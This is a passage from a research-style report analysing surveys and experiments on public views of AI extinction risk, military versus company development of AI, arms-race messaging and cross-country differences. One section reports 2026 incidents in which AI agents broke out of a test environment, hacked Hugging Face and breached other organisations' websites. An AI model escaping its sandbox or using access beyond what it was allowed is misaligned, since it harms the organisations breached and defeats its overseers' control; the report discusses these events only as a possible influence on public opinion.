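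Campaigners sometimes overstate this evidence. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, cites the Observatory's work in *Polls and surveys* and reports that American support for a government-mandated pause has risen from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the share who answered "yes" or "maybe" in April 2023 before they had seen any item, and only 22% had said "yes". If the 66% also includes "maybe", it measures openness to a pause more than support for one.

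Agreeing with a policy in a survey is also easier than acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. Johanna did find that both the frightening and the hopeful article made people more likely to say they would read about the risks or discuss them, but the effects were fairly small.

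There is good evidence that warnings can raise support for slowing or regulating AI, but much weaker evidence about how large or lasting the rise is. Greater support for a pause also doesn't show who people want to develop AI, because someone who wants companies to stop for six months may still want them to resume afterwards.

### How many people name AI as a cause of extinction

Outside experiments, people learn about AI's dangers from the news, from friends and from using the technology. The Existential Risk Observatory tracks the resulting awareness of risk by asking Americans to list three events they believe could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they name AI, "robots" or "computers" without being prompted, but not if they name only "technology".

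The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. By the time of the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, later in 2026, it had reached 34%. (The Observatory described the first rise, from 6.9% to 12.3%, as growth of 178%, but it is 78%.)

If the last two samples had 300 people each, we can test whether the rise between them could be chance. Both samples combined have an awareness of 29%, so

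z = (0.34 − 0.24) / √(0.29 × 0.71 × (1/300 + 1/300)) ≈ 2.7

If awareness had not changed, random samples of this size would differ by at least 10 points only about 7 times in 1,000.

The Observatory gives a sample of 300 in both posts, but the figure in the 2026 post may not have been updated. That post repeats the earlier description of the method almost word for word, and still mentions "the four surveys we ran" before listing five results. Even so, with 300 people in December 2025, the rise would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level as long as the later sample had more than about 100.

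The test accounts only for random sampling error, not for changes in who uses Prolific or in how the researchers classify borderline answers. The size of the rise is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17 points. The Existential Risk Observatory says that awareness is rising faster than before, which is possible but not established. Awareness rose by nine points in the 20 months to December 2025, and the same pace would have added about five points in another year, well within the interval.

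A weighted survey suggests that the levels are less reliable than the trend. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults a nearly identical question, weighted the answers to match the population, and estimated that 9% would name AI. The Observatory's figure for Britain, which PauseAI cites, is 19%. The surveys may have taken place at different times, but a gap this large suggests that the sample and method can affect the results a lot.

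The question's format also affects how many people name AI. When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that prompting might raise the figure because people find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, or because they already have it in mind but fear looking silly. Their respondents named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%) far more often than AI. They could name only three causes, so a person who takes the risk from AI seriously could easily leave it out.

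Conversely, people who name AI as a likely cause of extinction may consider extinction extremely unlikely, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The reply was that asking for a probability works no better, since many people give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI. The 2022 study supports this. Before seeing any warning, participants put the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average, but only 7% of the American sample and, as Elsey and Moss report, about 11% of the Dutch sample had named AI as one of the three likeliest causes.

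### The incidents of 2026 and the pace of AI

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same period, agents from several large technology firms breached the websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies. Pointer (2026) recounts in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI canceled the release of a new model in September over safety concerns.

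The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that this "rogue AI summer" helped to raise awareness, along with faster progress in AI itself. This is reasonable, since an AI agent escaping its test environment is an example of the loss of control that people who worry about extinction have in mind. But the leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown in 2026, and the Observatory did not measure awareness just before the incidents. Awareness had already risen from 15% to 24% before then. If it would have risen another five points anyway, everything new in 2026 accounts for about five points of the ten-point rise, and samples of 300 are too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

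By autumn, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The best evidence is a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% called the pace of AI development in the United States too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% to 54%), and adults under 30 were more likely to say so than those aged 60 and over (70% to 60%).

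People can think AI is developing too fast without fearing extinction. Many more Americans called the pace too fast than named AI as a cause of extinction in the Observatory's survey. The two samples differ, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Concern about jobs is an obvious alternative reason. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned both the film *Terminator* and the prospect of self-driving trucks replacing him.

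People can also think AI is developing too fast without wanting someone to slow it, and Pointer blurs this distinction when she writes that 70% of adults under 30 think the technology "should be slowed". In a separate YouGov survey for CBS News, taken on 16–18 September, Americans as a whole did want to slow AI development, though not stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

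These polls describe opinion after the incidents and can't show what caused it. To estimate the incidents' effect, a pollster would need to ask the same panel the same question in June and August, and even then news about jobs and data centers would complicate the comparison.

### Who should build it

The evidence on whether warnings change people's preferred developer is much weaker than the evidence on whether they change people's beliefs or views on regulation. The only evidence is Georgiadis's finding that support for military involvement did not rise. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their experiments, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but not preferred developer. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about it either.

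A warning might leave this preference alone because a system that nobody knows how to control is dangerous whether engineers build it for a company or for an army. Judging by their headlines, most of the items in the 2022 study seem to have been about the technology itself. The clearest exception was a Salon article headlined with a question about why we are "entrusting its development to tech CEOs". A reader who accepts this argument against companies might turn to scientists or an international body, or decide that nobody should build such a system.

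The warnings may also have changed many minds in opposite directions, so that the total barely changed. One person might conclude that only the military could guard such a dangerous system, while another might conclude that the military would turn it into a weapon. Testing this would require the number of people who switched each way, which Otto does not give.

Distrust of politicians may keep people worried about AI from turning to a government project. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it. Because the president commands the armed forces, that distrust could extend to a military project.

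Comparing people who know more about AI with those who know less can't show whether learning about its dangers changes whom they want to build it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, those who knew most about AI's abilities preferred scientific bodies to companies, but they differed from the others in more than knowledge. Changes over time can't show this either. If awareness of the risk strongly affected whom people want to build AI, its rise from 7% to 34% should have changed their answers, but nobody has asked Americans to rate the military as a builder since 2018.

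A randomised survey experiment could answer the question. Researchers would give some people a warning and others an unrelated text, then ask them once who should build advanced AI: the military, companies, both, an international laboratory or nobody. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in an answer that about half of people choose, or about 900 in each group to detect a rise from 15% to 20%. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment.

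## How learning about rival countries changes these views

When people read that China is building AI, they have to judge whether their own country can do without it, whereas a warning about AI asks them to judge whether it is too dangerous to build. If people reason as in a security dilemma, information about rivals may raise their support for military AI without improving their opinion of it.

An arms-race message presents AI as a contest between countries or warns of the dangers of such a contest. The first kind might raise support for military development of AI, and the second might lower it.

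Competition can make people accept risks, at least in a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, rather than from attitudes to risk alone. However, the participants were racing for their own payoffs, while most people only read about the race between countries.

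### When other countries go first

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, asked Americans about AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that more people opposed US development of these weapons than supported it, but a majority supported it if other nations developed them first. The survey covered 3,128 adults from Gallup's panel between 25 April and 5 May, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The headline names China, but the scenario concerned other countries in general.

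Brookings found a similar shift in August 2018, when it surveyed 2,000 adult internet users. It asked, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" and then repeated the question, adding "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

| Survey | Scenario | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | No condition | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Other countries develop the weapons first | 53% | 32% | 15% |
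| Brookings, 2018 | No condition | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings, 2018 | Adversaries already developing AI for warfare | 45% | 25% | 30% |

In both polls, support rose by about as much as opposition fell, so the undecided share hardly changed. Strong support also rose, from 12% to 25% in Gallup's survey, and the share answering "definitely yes" rose from 18% to 29% in Brookings' poll.

Men and older adults were more favorable in both years. When Brookings mentioned adversaries in its 2018 survey, 51% of men, 39% of women and 53% of senior citizens favored AI for warfare. In 2025, Gallup found more support for AI-enabled weapons among men, older adults and Republicans. Support was higher in 2025 than in 2018 whether or not the question mentioned adversaries, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because Brookings asked about AI for warfare in general and Gallup asked about autonomous weapons.

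Both pollsters asked the same people both questions, so differences between two samples can't explain the shifts. But asking twice can affect the answers. Respondents who hear the question again with adversaries added may infer that adversaries are supposed to matter, which would exaggerate the effect of mentioning them. Respondents may also want to seem consistent, which would hide some of that effect.

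The respondents may not have learned anything, because the questions asked them to suppose that other countries had acted rather than telling them that they had. In the same Gallup survey, 87% already thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. Many people who opposed American weapons therefore already believed in this threat, and may have had it in mind when they answered. The polls show that much of the opposition is conditional, but they don't show that a news report about a Chinese weapon would raise support by 14 or 15 points.

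### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Randomised experiments provide better evidence, because each person sees only one version of the facts. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of Carpenter's question but told some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. He found that support depended on such details. The Colgate Maroon-News article *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a later lecture in which Horowitz reported that people also became more supportive when they heard that other countries were developing the weapons.

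Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) criticized Horowitz for drawing conclusions about public opinion from answers that he had prompted. This is a fair objection to any claim that Americans already favor autonomous weapons, since few people form their views under the assumptions he supplied. It matters less here, because an experiment on information needs to vary the prompt.

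*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, supports Horowitz's finding. It reports that people became more favorable to lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers attribute this to concern for security, which they think can override moral opposition. But if news about allies has this effect on its own, fear of attack can't be the whole explanation. When friendly countries build a weapon, people may also infer that it works or has become normal. And in another experiment, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

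Why a person opposes these weapons probably affects how easily they change their mind. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of these attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether people object to the weapons themselves or to their likely results. Someone who thinks that machines should never decide to kill has little reason to reconsider on learning that China disagrees, but someone who fears that the weapons will make the world less safe might reconsider if being the only country without them seems even more dangerous.

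### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe tested several arms-race messages in their June 2018 survey. All 2,000 respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other purposes. A quarter of them, the control group, read nothing more. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives the texts that the other three groups read:

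- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and to develop military AI in partnership with American tech companies. A leaked memo by a national security official compares China's progress to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks:** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the likeliest cause of a third world war.
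- **Common humanity:** The warning about accidents is the same, but the quotation comes from Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and also that researchers can create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then judged two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even at the cost of some American advantages. The last two columns show the answers on investment, scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the share of respondents who agreed with the statement on cooperation.

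| Group | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: average score | Cooperate: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

Only the war-risks message, the one with Musk's quotation, had a detectable effect. The share of people who agreed with investing in military AI fell by about 3 percentage points. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the message reduced agreement "by 27%", which readers could easily mistake for a drop of 27 percentage points, from 49% to 22%.

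The 27% is a relative change in the average score. The Centre for the Governance of AI says that it replaced "don't know" answers with the average for the whole sample. With that adjustment, the control group's score is 0.614 and the war-risks group's score is 0.446, so

relative change = (0.446 − 0.614) / 0.614 ≈ −27%

This percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the averages would be 3.614 and 3.446, a fall of less than 5%. It is clearer to say the average fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, as if one reader in six had moved down one step. GovAI's *Executive summary* likewise says the message "slightly decreases" support.

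Even this small effect is uncertain. The 0.17-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.14, ignoring the survey weights. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two statements. Even if none of the messages had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large would be up to about 9%. The war-risks message probably did reduce support for investment, but the result needs replication.

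### Why the other messages did little

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, read that China was investing billions in military AI before judging the statements, so the nationalist text added little new information. The experiment therefore measures the effect of each extra passage and can't show how first learning about the arms race changed people's views. Its results don't conflict with the later finding that information about rivals raises support for autonomous weapons.

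The statements also contained much of the messages' content. The statement about investment mentioned the dangers of both falling behind China and worsening the arms race, so respondents in the control group saw the main argument on each side before answering.

It is harder to explain why only the Musk warning reduced support, because both warnings used the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and differed only in the quotation. Musk blamed competition between countries, which the investment statement proposed to intensify. Hawking spoke about AI in general and ended hopefully. This difference could explain the result, but so could chance or a difference in how people saw the two men.

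Many respondents saw no conflict between more military AI and cooperation with China, which may have weakened the effect of every message. Across the whole sample, the correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, so whether someone wanted more military AI barely predicted whether they wanted cooperation. The correlation was −0.12 among those who read about war risks, which is still weak (GovAI, *Appendix C*). The 2025 experiment on autonomous weapons likewise found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. GovAI suggests testing longer articles or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

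### How much people want to lead

If most people already see AI as a race with China, another short message about that race may not change their views much. In RAND's spring 2025 survey, 37% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI 10 out of 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6.

People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership, after controlling for sex, education and age. RAND's researchers infer that people want America to lead because of the opportunities AI offers, while their worry about China comes from their broader views of the country. That is plausible, though people who follow AI may think everything about it matters more. If RAND is right, teaching people about AI would not by itself make them more worried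 about China.

In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called US leadership extremely or very important (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats), and another 34% called it somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to the 72% who chose 6 or more on RAND's scale, so the different answer options could entirely explain why the 43% looks like a decline from RAND's earlier result.

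Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, 12% think the United States is, and a third are not sure. American companies build the most capable systems, so many people appear to be misinformed. A similar belief existed in 2018, when 53% of the people Zhang and Dafoe asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of the people they asked about the United States. Learning that the United States leads might calm people who think it is losing, or make them more determined to protect the lead.

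American politicians use the AI race with China mainly as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that some promoters of the race want government contracts or looser rules, and that the idea of a race may misrepresent China's priorities.

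Voters seem less convinced than policymakers in Washington that the US should stay ahead of China in AI if that means looser rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations with an interest in restricting AI. Both polls concern regulation, and someone who wants strict rules for companies could still want the military to match China's weapons.

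### Building, using and spending

Rivalry most clearly affects views on whether the country should have military AI. Two experiments and two polls had consistent results on this, but nearly all of the evidence concerns weapons, and none of it concerns advanced AI, which would also have many civilian uses.

The evidence on spending is weaker and more mixed. The nationalist message in 2018 did not raise support for investing in military AI, and the warning about war lowered it slightly. About half of the control group supported more investment, but they had also read about the race, so it is unclear how many would have supported it otherwise.

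It is not known whether rivalry makes people prefer that the military build AI. Brookings did not say who would develop AI for warfare. Vigers and Lall refer to development by "the U.S." when they give the results and by "the U.S. military" when they sum up, though the two need not be the same. For example, in July 2025, two months after the survey, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Zhang and Dafoe's statement about investment doesn't separate the builders either, since its examples were research funding for the military and universities, and collaboration with tech companies on military AI.

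Fear of a rival country could increase support for either military or private-company development of AI. People who worry about spies might prefer the military, while those who worry mainly about speed might prefer companies, because they already have the best systems. In Sargent and colleagues' survey, concern about China was associated with trust in both the government and private firms as operators. If that pattern extends to building advanced AI, news about China would mostly raise support for an American project of some kind, and support for joint involvement might rise the most.

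## How preferences and responses to information differ between countries

Most of the experiments on warnings and rival countries surveyed only Americans. Before applying their results elsewhere, we need to know whether people in other countries have different preferences, and whether the same information changes their views by a different amount. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 50% in another support an autonomous weapon, and reading about its accuracy raises support to 40% and 60%. The two countries have different preferences, but the information raises support by 10 percentage points in both.

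Asking the same question in several countries can reveal different preferences. To test whether information has different effects across countries, researchers need to run a randomised survey experiment in each one, and they have run very few on military AI.

### Confidence in armed forces and technology companies

The broadest comparison of the military with companies comes from a survey by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) reports how much confidence people in 17 countries had in various bodies, including defense forces and technology companies, to "develop and govern AI" in the public's best interests. More than 17,000 people took part, according to the University of Queensland's *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (2023), or about 1,000 per country. They answered before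 Brazil's election in October 2022, and so before ChatGPT's release.

The table shows the share of people with moderate to high confidence in each body, for every country except the United Kingdom and the United States. Gillespie and colleagues often give a single range for the three most trusted bodies, so the shares for the other bodies must fall below it. Many entries are therefore limits rather than exact figures.

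| Country | Defense forces | Technology companies | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 79–81% | 63% | Defense forces |
| Canada | 79–83% | 61% | Defense forces |
| Estonia | 86–93% | 70% | Defense forces |
| Finland | 87–90% | 60–64% | Defense forces |
| France | 80–86% | 61–80% | Defense forces |
| Germany | 77–89% | 63–77% | Defense forces |
| India | 98% | 87% | Defense forces |
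| Israel | 81–84% | at most 81% | Defense forces |
| Netherlands | 85–92% | 63–85% | Defense forces |
| Singapore | 91% | 81–91% | Defense forces, or level |
| Japan | at most 77% | 77–81% | Technology companies |
| South Africa | at most 90% | 90–92% | Technology companies |
| South Korea | 66–81% | 81–85% | Technology companies |
| Brazil | 70–93% | 70–93% | Unclear |
| China | 86–99% | 86–99% | Unclear |

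Defense forces were ahead in nine of these fifteen countries and companies in three. In Australia, Canada, Estonia and Finland the gap was at least 16 points, far more than sampling error could produce. The claim that people prefer companies to the military is therefore false in most of these countries, at least when people rate each body separately.

The question has two weaknesses as evidence of whom people trust to build AI. It asks about developing and governing AI together, so some people may have trusted the armed forces to govern AI but not to build it. The figures also count moderate confidence the same as high confidence, so more people might still pick companies if asked to choose between them and the armed forces. Neither would necessarily be the top choice from a longer list, because universities and international research organizations were among the three most trusted bodies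 in all eleven countries for which Gillespie and colleagues name a top three.

A larger survey two years later left out the military. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports how many of them had moderate to high confidence in five kinds of organization to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

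| Body | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 88% | 85% |
| Healthcare institutions | 80% | 78% |
| Big technology companies | 84% | 64% |
| Commercial organizations | 75% | 60% |
| Government | 65% | 58% |

Confidence in big technology companies differs far more between emerging and advanced economies than confidence in universities or government does. More than 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in these companies, compared with between 46% and 60% in eight richer countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Australia. Both groups of countries had more confidence in big technology companies than in government, but this is weak evidence of how they view the military, since Americans in 2018 trusted the military far more than civilian government.

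The two surveys can't show whether confidence in companies has fallen. In Australia, confidence was 63% in the first survey and 60% or less in the second, but the second asked about "big" technology companies and gave examples such as Facebook and Huawei. This wording may have lowered the figure, since Americans in 2018 trusted individual firms less than tech companies in general.

### Government rules or company rules

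The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is more precise about differences between countries, but it concerns who should regulate AI rather than who should build it. It took place in December 2025 with at least 2,000 people each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

One pair of proposals might consist of national safety rules set by government and international rules set by technology firms to promote innovation. Each person compared three pairs for each of three uses of AI (in the workplace, policing and warfare), after reading a short text on the benefits and risks of that use.

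A feature's marginal mean is the percentage of proposals with that feature that respondents chose. It would be 50% if the feature made no difference. Across the seven countries, the published estimates imply marginal means of about 51.5% for government authorities and 48.6% for technology firms.

These figures slightly understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals came from the same kind of body. In those pairs, respondents had to choose a government proposal half the time or, when both came from firms, never had one to choose. If *x* is the share who chose the government proposal when the two differed, then

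0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *x* = 51.5%

and *x* is about 53%. The same calculation for China gives 59%. Even there, about four choices in ten went to the technology firms.

The next table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative.

| Country | Government, not firms | Margin of error | Safety, not innovation | International, not national |
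|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | +10.5 | 1.5 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +5.7 | 1.5 | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | 3.0 | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +2.8 | 1.5 | +16.8 | +0.4 |
| India | +1.6 | 3.1 | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| Brazil | −2.6 | 1.8 | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | −3.0 | 3.5 | +14.2 | +7.0 |
| All seven | +2.9 | 0.9 | +12.5 | +2.9 |

*The margin of error is for the preference for government over firms.*

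People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians leaned slightly toward company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The 7.7-point difference between China and the United States is well outside the margin of error of about 2 points.

South Africans leaned toward companies at least as much as Brazilians did, but their result is less certain because a few respondents with little schooling carry very large weights. The difference between the two countries' results is therefore not real evidence that their preferences differ. Weighting has a similar effect in India, where the preference for government is statistically significant only without the weights.

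Differences within countries can be as large as those between them. People with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job favored government over firms by 8.6 points more than people with none of the three. Left-wing and right-wing respondents differed only modestly.

The area of use also mattered:

| Area | Government, not firms | Safety, not innovation | International, not national |
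|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | +0.6 | +12.1 | +2.2 |
| Policing | +4.6 | +11.8 | +1.6 |
| Warfare | +3.4 | +13.7 | +5.0 |

For warfare, people in every country preferred safety over innovation, but this preference was weakest in China and India. The Chinese had the strongest preference for government rules and also strongly preferred national rules over international ones, while Americans had no significant preference between the two. In most countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. Brazilians and South Africans leaned toward companies on workplace AI, but not on warfare or policing.

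A government that regulates AI in warfare is limiting its own forces, whereas its rules for AI in offices limit other organizations. People who choose government rules for warfare therefore don't necessarily want outside control of the military. International rules would be a stronger check, which may be why people wanted them more for warfare than for the other areas.

The preference for government also depended on the order in which respondents saw the areas. It was 4 points stronger in the second area and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the average across all three was only 2.9 points, the preference must have been close to zero in the first area. Perhaps people noticed the difference between governments and firms only after several comparisons. A survey with a single question could easily miss such a small preference.

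Results are similar when people rate each regulator separately. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 69% agreed that government or existing regulators should regulate AI, 65% agreed that industry should, and 76% wanted international law, so many people evidently accept several regulators.

### The same information in four countries

The best evidence on whether information has different effects in different countries comes from *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues. They ran the same experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose favorable results afterward.

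Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the results. Earlier experiments had mostly asked Americans about attacks on terrorists, so their results might have depended on a target that few people sympathize with. The type of enemy had no significant effect in the new study, which makes that less likely.

The same team had already tested how Americans respond to information about targeting risks. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that people quickly came to favor autonomous weapons when they read that these were less likely than human-operated weapons to misidentify targets. Mentioning who would be responsible for mistakes, or the indignity of automated killing, had little effect. If this holds in the other three countries, much of the opposition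 there is also about errors that better technology could reduce.

How similar the effects were is hard to judge, because the summary of the four-country study gives no effect sizes or sample sizes. Differences between effects are also difficult to detect. Suppose that 500 people in each country read that the weapons make fewer mistakes and another 500 don't. If about half of people support the weapons, the margins of error are

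- for the effect in one country: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 6.2 points
- for the difference between two countries' effects: 1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 8.8 points

A finding of "no significant difference" between countries rules out large differences only if the samples were large. With small samples, an effect of 10 points in the United States might not differ significantly from one of 4 points in Brazil, although it is more than twice as large.

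The experiment also covers only one kind of information, the risk of hitting the wrong target. That risk means much the same thing everywhere, but news about a rival depends on who the rival is. Americans who read about Chinese weapons and Chinese people who read about American weapons learn about different threats, so their responses could differ even if people in both countries reason about accuracy in the same way.

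Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than those in the other three countries, but older polls suggest that this is not a fixed national trait. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives these results from 2018:

| Country | Support use in war | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
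| Brazil | 36% | 46% |
| China | 32% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 52% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 54% |

The Chinese were then more opposed than Americans or Brazilians. The change could reflect new attitudes, different wording or different samples. It probably doesn't reflect a worldwide shift between 2018 and 2020, because an Ipsos poll in 28 countries in December 2020 found 62% opposed and 21% in favor, almost the same as in 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned that poll, and Human Rights Watch describes it in *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

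### Why countries might differ

Trust in government is the most obvious explanation for these differences. In 2022, 99% of Chinese respondents had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and govern AI, while 52% of South Africans had little or none. China and South Africa are also at opposite ends of Lundgren and Tallberg's results. Within countries, people who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly than those who did not.

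A country's level of trust in government doesn't reliably predict whether its people prefer government or company rules for AI. People who trust government also tend to trust technology companies, with a correlation of 0.44 across Lundgren and Tallberg's sample. Their preference should depend on which of the two they trust more, but this doesn't hold in Germany. Germans had less confidence in their government to develop and govern AI than in any other body, including technology companies, yet they clearly preferred government rules to company rules. They may think that companies are more competent but shouldn't regulate themselves. If so, we can't infer whom people want to regulate AI from whom they trust to build it, or the reverse.

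Experience of war or a nearby threat might make people trust the armed forces more. Gillespie and colleagues list defense forces first among the three most trusted bodies in Estonia, Finland and Israel, but last of the three in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. If the bodies are listed in order of trust, people in countries with a more immediate threat do trust their armed forces more relative to universities.

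South Korea doesn't fit this explanation. It faces a hostile neighbor with nuclear weapons and has conscription, like Estonia, Finland and Israel, but its people had more confidence in technology companies than in defense forces. Threat also doesn't consistently raise support for military AI. In the nine-country study, Taiwan had the second-highest support and Finland the second-lowest. Threat may increase people's confidence in an army they already respect without making them want the army to use more AI.

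A country's place in the AI industry seems to matter most for people's views on international rules. China and the United States have the leading AI companies, and they were the only two countries where respondents did not prefer international rules to national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries have more to lose from sharing control, and that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to company rules because their governments are less equipped to regulate complex technology. Both ideas are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them, since China and the United States share other traits, such as great military power.

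Having successful technology companies at home doesn't by itself make people trust them. Their success could explain the results in South Korea and Japan, but confidence in technology companies is also very high in South Africa, which has no leading AI company, and much lower in the United States, where most of the leading ones are based. Hopes for economic growth may explain more, because people in emerging economies expect AI to help them catch up with richer countries, but the surveys don't test whether those hopes cause the confidence.

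Some respondents in China may not feel free to criticize the government or the army, so their answers may not reflect their views. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal in Lundgren and Tallberg's study higher than people elsewhere did. Making people choose between two proposals corrects for a general habit of giving high ratings, but not for caution about choosing companies over the state. The design still gives respondents some protection, because someone who picks a company's proposal could be choosing it for its aim or scope.

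Caution about criticizing the state is unlikely to explain all the Chinese results. It would not obviously lead more than 90% of people to express confidence in big technology companies, or 60% to oppose autonomous weapons in 2018. It could still inflate the preference for government rules by several points, but these data are not enough to estimate the effect.

A list experiment could estimate how many people agree with a sensitive statement without any individual revealing their answer. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The army should not develop AI." They ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Lundgren and Tallberg did not include such a test.

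### Countries and regions without direct evidence

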